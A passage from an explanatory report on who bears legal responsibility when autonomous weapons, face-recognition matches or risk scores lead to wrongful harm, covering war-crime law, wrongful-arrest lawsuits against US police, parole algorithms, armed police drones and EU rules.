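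The Kunduz crew matched a building to a description, much as software matches an image to a target profile. The Kabul team had many people watching hours of video. Both avoided a war crimes charge because they lacked intent, and someone who launched a faulty drone probably would too.

Guided missiles raise similar problems. Euromaidan Press' *Repeated Russian missile-targeting failures may themselves violate the laws of war* (2026) discusses a report by the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds on four Russian strikes. The group found a war crime in only one, a missile attack on a pizzeria in Kramatorsk in June 2023 that killed 13 people, and could not settle the question for the other three. Soldiers had been present at all four sites, so it was hard to establish what the attackers had meant to hit. In an interview with Euromaidan Press, Volodymyr Hryshko argued that an army that repeatedly fails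 to take feasible precautions may break the law even if it did not mean to harm civilians. The same reasoning would apply to an army that kept launching drones it knew to be unreliable.

### How much of the gap is new

Human Rights Watch makes its best case for a new accountability gap by comparing a robot with a soldier. A soldier who deliberately shoots a prisoner can go to prison even if the commander had no warning. If a robot shoots a prisoner, there may be nobody to convict until its behaviour has given a commander reason to expect more such shootings. But this comparison concerns acts that would be deliberate in a person, and most of the mistakes discussed in this debate would not make a soldier a war criminal either.

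| What happened | If a soldier fired | If a machine selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ordered an attack on civilians | Soldier and whoever gave the order | Operator and whoever gave the order |
| Nobody ordered it, and a soldier who did it would have acted deliberately | Soldier | Usually nobody |
| Careless mistake | Rarely a war crime, but perhaps a disciplinary offence | The same, if anyone can trace the carelessness |
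| Honest mistake despite proper precautions | Nobody | Nobody |

The second row is the new gap, and it includes Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The gap is important in principle but may be small in practice, since a drone that searches for vehicles matching stored images has no motive to murder anyone.

However, autonomous weapons could widen the existing gap in accountability for mistakes. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that remotely piloted drones had already spread responsibility across distant chains of command, and that full autonomy will spread it further. The Kunduz investigators could discipline 16 people because each had departed from a procedure. If software misreads an image, somebody may have carelessly skipped a test two years earlier, or nobody may have been careless. An army that can attack more often because it needs no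 pilots will also have more of these cases.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when jamming cuts contact with a drone, nobody can check what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. That claim is too general, since Ukrainian investigators say they could read the unencrypted minicomputer from Zaporizhzhia. A machine can leave a better record than a frightened soldier's memory, but an army that expects to lose drones over enemy territory has good military reasons to make that record unreadable.

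### Four proposed repairs

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed one remedy in "War Torts" (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof accepted that an autonomous weapon might do something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She argued that the state should then be liable for serious violations of the law of war, so that victims need not find a guilty individual. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. That extension matters to the farmer's family, because an army that took proper precautions may have acted lawfully.

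War torts would remove the need to prove intent and give armies a financial reason to test their weapons. They would not satisfy people who want somebody condemned, and they would deter little if the payments were small. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, compensation for all 42 deaths comes to $252,000. For the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for 248 victims, without accepting legal liability. That was about $249,000 each, roughly 40 times the Kunduz rate. The payment settled a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice, which suggests that victims do better when someone can take the state to court. War torts would need a court of that kind, and states that expect to be defendants have little reason to create one.

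A crime of reckless deployment would deal with the gap in Article 30 by covering anyone who launched an autonomous weapon while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it would attack civilians. An officer who launched the drone with the one-in-50 error rate near a busy road could then face trial, though he might be acquitted if the target was important enough to justify the risk.

The new crime would still not cover an officer who reasonably relied on good tests. It could even reward ignorance, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and an officer who never opened the test report could say he did not know of any. The law would therefore need to separately require officers to read the results before launch. States could add the crime to the Rome Statute, but such an amendment binds only the members that accept it. National parliaments could act sooner. But American military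 law already punishes manslaughter and dereliction of duty, and nobody stood trial for Kunduz. Another offence would not have helped much if the military did not want to prosecute.

Mandatory logs would address the problem of evidence. Each weapon would record its software version, its target profile, the limits on its mission, who authorised the launch and what its sensors detected. From this log, a court could tell whether the imaginary depot drone had misread an image or somebody had entered the wrong coordinates. Investigators could also check whether the same error had occurred before, and so whether a commander had been on notice.

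But the army would normally hold the weapon's logs, and it could classify them. The US military released video of the Kabul strike in January 2022 only after The New York Times sued for it. A copy held by an outside body, sealed when the weapon is launched and updated after it returns, would be harder to alter. It would still contain little about the final seconds of a drone that exploded beyond radio range. A recording can also explain a mistake without leading to anyone's punishment, as happened after the Kabul strike.

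The remaining proposal is to name one person responsible for each system throughout its service. Britain's Ministry of Defence has moved some way towards this by requiring its main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The government experts due to draft an international text could include such a duty. They might also require each supplier to name someone, since Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that their latest text assigned no responsibility to technology companies.

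Making one named officer responsible for the weapon would make it harder for the programmers, the testers and the commander to blame one another. The officer would need access to every test result and incident report, and the authority to ground the weapon. Without these, the officer would be a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures he had little power to prevent. Even with them, he would not be guilty of a crime merely because the weapon had failed, since criminal law still requires fault. The arrangement also depends on the officer's superiors wanting the weapon to spare civilians. If Russian commanders chose petrol stations as targets, an officer in charge of the drones could have signed for every launch, and the superiors who could discipline him would have been the ones who wanted the attacks.

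## Who answers when police or prisons rely on a machine?

In peacetime, a person harmed by police or prison officials has more ways to seek redress than the family of someone killed by a drone. The police force can discipline the officer, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. A court can review the decision and, for example, dismiss a criminal case. The victim can also sue the officer, the city or the company that supplied the software. Americans arrested after false face matches have tried most of these options, with mixed results.

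### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Detectives sent a blurred still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, who ran it through face-matching software. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had been nowhere near the shop.

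The police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

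The lineup largely repeated the evidence from the software's match. Face-matching software looks for people who resemble the person in the picture, so an innocent person it selects will often look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 30% of the software's leads are correct, and witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If they pick out an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 30% to about 86%. If they pick out an innocent lookalike half the time, it raises the probability only to about 38%. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way.

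The ACLU and its partners sued the detective, the city and its police chief in 2021. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city did not admit liability, but it accepted new rules, which are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

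Detroit police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. They must also have an independent reason to suspect someone before they hold a lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know which photograph shows the suspect. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. In their report, they must describe any flaws in the image and warn that any match is false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Police may run face recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes and serious home invasions, so they could not now run the search that led them to Williams.

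An officer who breaks these rules commits major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The city also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face matches between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Detroit has promised not to weaken the rules before then, but it could relax them afterward with its police board's approval.

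Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), a machine-written summary. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but some of the searches police no longer run might have led them to a violent criminal.

### The known cases

In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false face recognition match. The earliest arrest was in 2019, and most of the 14 are Black. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, so the known total is at least 15. There is no national count of face searches, so this total does not give an error rate.

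The true number is probably higher, because people can't complain about a match they never hear of. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list, and someone on the list ran it through face-matching software. Police in two of the three counties involved learned only that somebody had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say the police concealed the face match from the court when they applied for warrants.

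Courts may need to know about a face match even when the suspect is guilty. In a brief in *State v. Tolbert*, the ACLU of Ohio argues that Cleveland police improperly hid their reliance on a match when they sought a search warrant in a murder investigation. Unless police disclose the match, the judge cannot ask how good the picture was and the defendant cannot challenge the search on that ground.

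### Discipline and prosecution

Internal discipline depends on whether the police force wants to impose it. Detroit's police chief called the work on Robert Williams's case "clearly sloppy", according to Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). After a false match put Angela Lipps in jail, police in North Dakota acknowledged "a few errors" and changed their rules on AI, but Vagle notes that they did not apologize to her.

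A breach of written rules may also give the victim no grounds to sue. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a proven breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. If a detective ignored a ban on arresting people on a match alone, the victim would therefore have to show that the arrest broke some other law.

A criminal conviction is even harder to get. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to violate someone's constitutional rights *wilfully*. An officer who lied to a judge about a match might be guilty of this or of perjury, but one who believed the software would probably be guilty of neither.

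### Suing the officer

Most victims sue under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. An arrest is unlawful if the officer lacked *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person had committed a crime. Even then, *qualified immunity* protects the officer from damages unless earlier law had established the person's right so clearly that a reasonable officer would have known about it.

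A warrant gives the officer more protection. The victim usually has to prove that the officer misled the magistrate about something essential, and did so knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how strong this protection can be. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of helping in an armed carjacking. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a face search had produced 73 candidates, and an investigator had narrowed them down to her. The carjacking victim then picked her from a photo lineup that used a police photograph taken eight years earlier. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the detective's request for a warrant.

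When the detective saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that this was the wrong woman. But she said she could not disregard a valid warrant, and she failed to reach a prosecutor who could have it dismissed. Woodruff was released that evening and went to hospital with contractions. Prosecutors dropped the charges almost three weeks later.

Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective in August 2025. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her arm that the woman in the security video did not seem to have. Levy thought the detective might have been negligent in leaving this out of the warrant request, but not reckless, and the detective had not known about the pregnancy. Levy also found that an officer who has no evidence of innocence has no legal duty to investigate further. This rule gives a detective little reason to make a simple check, such as driving to the suspect's house.

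Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons". She did not decide whether the face match had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had not adopted that argument. The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that the lawyer said an appeal was under way. Suing the others who approved the warrant would have been no easier, because American law gives judges, and usually prosecutors, absolute immunity for such decisions.

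Osorio has done better so far. He was arrested on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith let his lawsuit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. He saw good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no jury has heard the case.

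An officer in Reno, Nevada, had more success arguing that he had relied on the software in good faith. In September 2023 Jason Killinger went to a casino, where a face-matching system identified him as a man banned for sleeping there. Killinger says he offered several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle registration. The officer, Richard Jager, replied that the software had found a "100% match" and suggested that Killinger had two identities. Fingerprints later cleared Killinger. Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest, but he still faces other claims, including fabrication of evidence (Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*).

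Good faith is a reasonable defence for an officer whose employer has never explained that software can be wrong. That defence should weaken as police forces write warnings into their policies and judges rule on more cases. But the law develops slowly, because judges may grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated a right, and settlements create no precedent. When Michael Oliver sued over another false match in Detroit, the detective pleaded qualified immunity, but the parties settled in 2024 before the judge ruled on it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). Robert Williams's settlement changed police practice in Detroit but gave victims elsewhere no ruling to rely on. Meredith's opinion is more useful to them, although it does not bind other judges.

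### Suing the city or the supplier

A city does not have qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for what its officers do. The victim has to show that the violation resulted from a policy, an established custom or a failure to train officers that amounted to deliberate indifference. This can be easier if the police have made the same mistake many times. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager said he had responded to such matches as many as hundreds of times. If that is true, it helps Killinger prove a custom. Judge Du has allowed him to add the city to his lawsuit. Lipps is claiming $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026)).

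Responsibility can also be spread across several agencies. Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach in Florida, was arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child there. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the Jacksonville sheriff's office used a system operated by another county's sheriff, with algorithms from the company Idemia. The system gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%, which is not the probability that he was the suspect. Police in Jacksonville Beach then obtained the arrest warrant. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon sues Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the Jacksonville sheriff, but not Idemia.

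Software suppliers are difficult to sue because the police decide whom to arrest. The company whose software picked out Lipps says that trained officers must corroborate any match, and a supplier can point to such an instruction if it is sued. Section 1983 generally applies to public officials, so a victim suing a supplier would usually have to prove that the product was defective or that the company was negligent. Even good face-matching software sometimes returns an innocent lookalike, so one false match does not prove either. A business that uses the software and calls the police may be easier to sue, and the casino in Killinger's case paid him an undisclosed sum to settle.

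Trade secrecy makes it harder to find out whether the software was faulty, but courts can order disclosure. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the face-matching system that had led police to him, including its error rates. Judges can also let a defendant's expert examine a program while forbidding the expert to share it with the developer's competitors.

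### Contesting a score from prison

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the use of a secret formula in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing in part his high scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk program. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the program's maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed the answers.

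The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the scores, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the decision. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the program's secrecy and possible bias against minorities. These warnings have limited value, because a judge learns from them to be cautious but not whether a particular defendant's score is too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

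Even a factual error can be hard to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board refused to release him in 2016. He couldn't prove how much the mistake mattered because the weight given to each answer was secret. The board released him the following year.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, won a more useful ruling by arguing that the prison service had never established that its psychological and risk tests were accurate for Indigenous prisoners like him. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the service had broken its legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep accurate information. The court didn't find that the tests were biased or order anyone's release, but Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong, which a prisoner can rarely do.

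The Loomis decision is a poor precedent for Louisiana's parole score, because the Wisconsin court relied on a judge's ability to disregard COMPAS. A Louisiana prisoner whose rating is too high never reaches a board that could disregard it. Calvin Alexander told ProPublica that prisoners have "no idea of how they come up with these scores", and that officials said he could do nothing to change his score. Public bodies developed the score, so trade secrecy should be less of a barrier than it was for Loomis, but the corrections department declined to answer ProPublica's questions.

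A due process claim would still face a serious obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in 1979 that prisoners have no constitutional right to parole. Where a state creates such a right, the Constitution guarantees only a basic hearing and reasons for the decision. Louisiana could argue that a prisoner who is ineligible for parole has no right to either.

Prisoners could also challenge the law's timing. The Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's law appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court asked whether a change in parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. To show such a risk, prisoners could point out that almost half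 of Louisiana's parole hearings used to end in release, though the rate for people with moderate or high ratings may have been lower.

Such a challenge would not help people who commit crimes in Louisiana now, because the state has abolished parole for nearly everyone whose offence took place after 1 August 2024.

### Police robots and drones that use force

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. After hours of negotiation, officers steered a bomb-disposal robot towards his hiding place and detonated explosives it carried, killing him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes this as the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot.

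In January 2018, a grand jury declined to charge any officer. It was easy to tell who was responsible, because the police chief had approved the plan and officers controlled the robot throughout. It was harder to judge whether the killing was necessary, and the grand jury's decision settled only whether anyone would face criminal charges. Johnson was armed and had threatened to use bombs, but the police had him surrounded. Because they used a robot, no officer had to approach him, which made it more feasible to wait or to try something less deadly.

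In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at risk and other options would not work. The police wanted the option of sending a robot carrying explosives against someone such as a mass shooter. A week later, after protests, the board banned police from using robots to kill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls San Francisco the first city to adopt such a ban.

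Companies have since put more effort into drones. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed a drone that could fire one at a school shooter. Most of its ethics board had advised against a trial of armed drones, and nine members resigned over the announcement. Axon then paused the project. The former members recommended that a human always decide whether to use force, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

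In June 2026 EFF warned that the idea was returning. Adam Bry, head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, had called it "misguided" for a company to write rules on how customers may use its drones. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF fears that police will arm drones too. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. Its drones can crash into a gunman or spray him with an irritant. By February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had permission to run programmes that send a drone to an emergency ahead of officers (TechSpot's *First responder drones spreading rapidly across US*). Those drones are not armed, but a police force that already has drones and trained pilots would find it easier to add weapons.

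The case for arming police drones resembles Arkin's argument about self-preservation. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that using a drone with a human pilot and a weapon not meant to kill is "far safer than sending an armed human being" into a dangerous situation (quoted in Police Magazine). A drone might also reach a school several minutes before an officer, which may save children's lives. EFF replies that demonstrations have mostly involved drones hitting motionless mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman who shoots at a drone might hit people fleeing behind it. Even if the drones work against school shooters, police could begin using them in much less serious situations.

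North Dakota has banned police drones with lethal weapons since 2015, though the ban does not cover Tasers or pepper spray. Guariglia's claim in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots is therefore somewhat too sweeping. A Massachusetts bill, first proposed in 2023, would ban weapons on robots and drones, with exceptions for the armed forces and bomb squads. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants laws that cover both robots and drones, forbid less-lethal weapons as well as deadly ones, and stop police from buying armed models.

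If a police drone injured a bystander, the pilot could claim qualified immunity, and the lack of earlier rulings on armed drones would help the defence. American courts also give leeway to officers who make split-second decisions in dangerous circumstances, but a pilot in a safe control room should get less unless someone else was in immediate danger.

### European limits on automated decisions

To prevent some of these wrongs, European law restricts how officials use software. The EU's directive on police data, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018, covers police, criminal courts and prisons. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can permit such decisions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. Louisiana's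 parole rule would probably fail this test, because nobody can overrule the score.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a decision might fall outside the ban even if an official spends only a few seconds approving each score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned general data protection law, but the police directive has similar wording.

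The EU's AI Act bans companies and police from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It also bans anyone from building a face-matching database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Vagle writes that the software that picked out Lipps searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, the kind of database this rule targets. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to find victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve its use beforehand.

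Other police and prison software, including many programs that estimate the risk of reoffending, belongs to a "high-risk" category. Suppliers must check their data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role. Police may not rely on a face match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This rule is weaker than Detroit's, since a match followed by a lineup would apparently be enough to meet it.

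These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them.

| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on automated decisions by police and prisons | May 2018 |
| AI Act's bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Product liability for software | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk police and prison systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems that public authorities already use | August 2030 |

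Britain is outside these EU rules. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* says that British police have used face recognition without any act of Parliament that specifically authorises it. But people in Britain can ask a court to review a police practice even if nobody has arrested them. Ed Bridges did this after cameras scanned him in Cardiff, and he won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The court ruled that South Wales Police had given officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and had not properly checked its software for bias.

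The product liability rules will make it easier to sue software suppliers in the EU. They treat software as a product, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence or can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Compensation covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so a person wrongly jailed after a face match could not claim under these rules for the lost months themselves.
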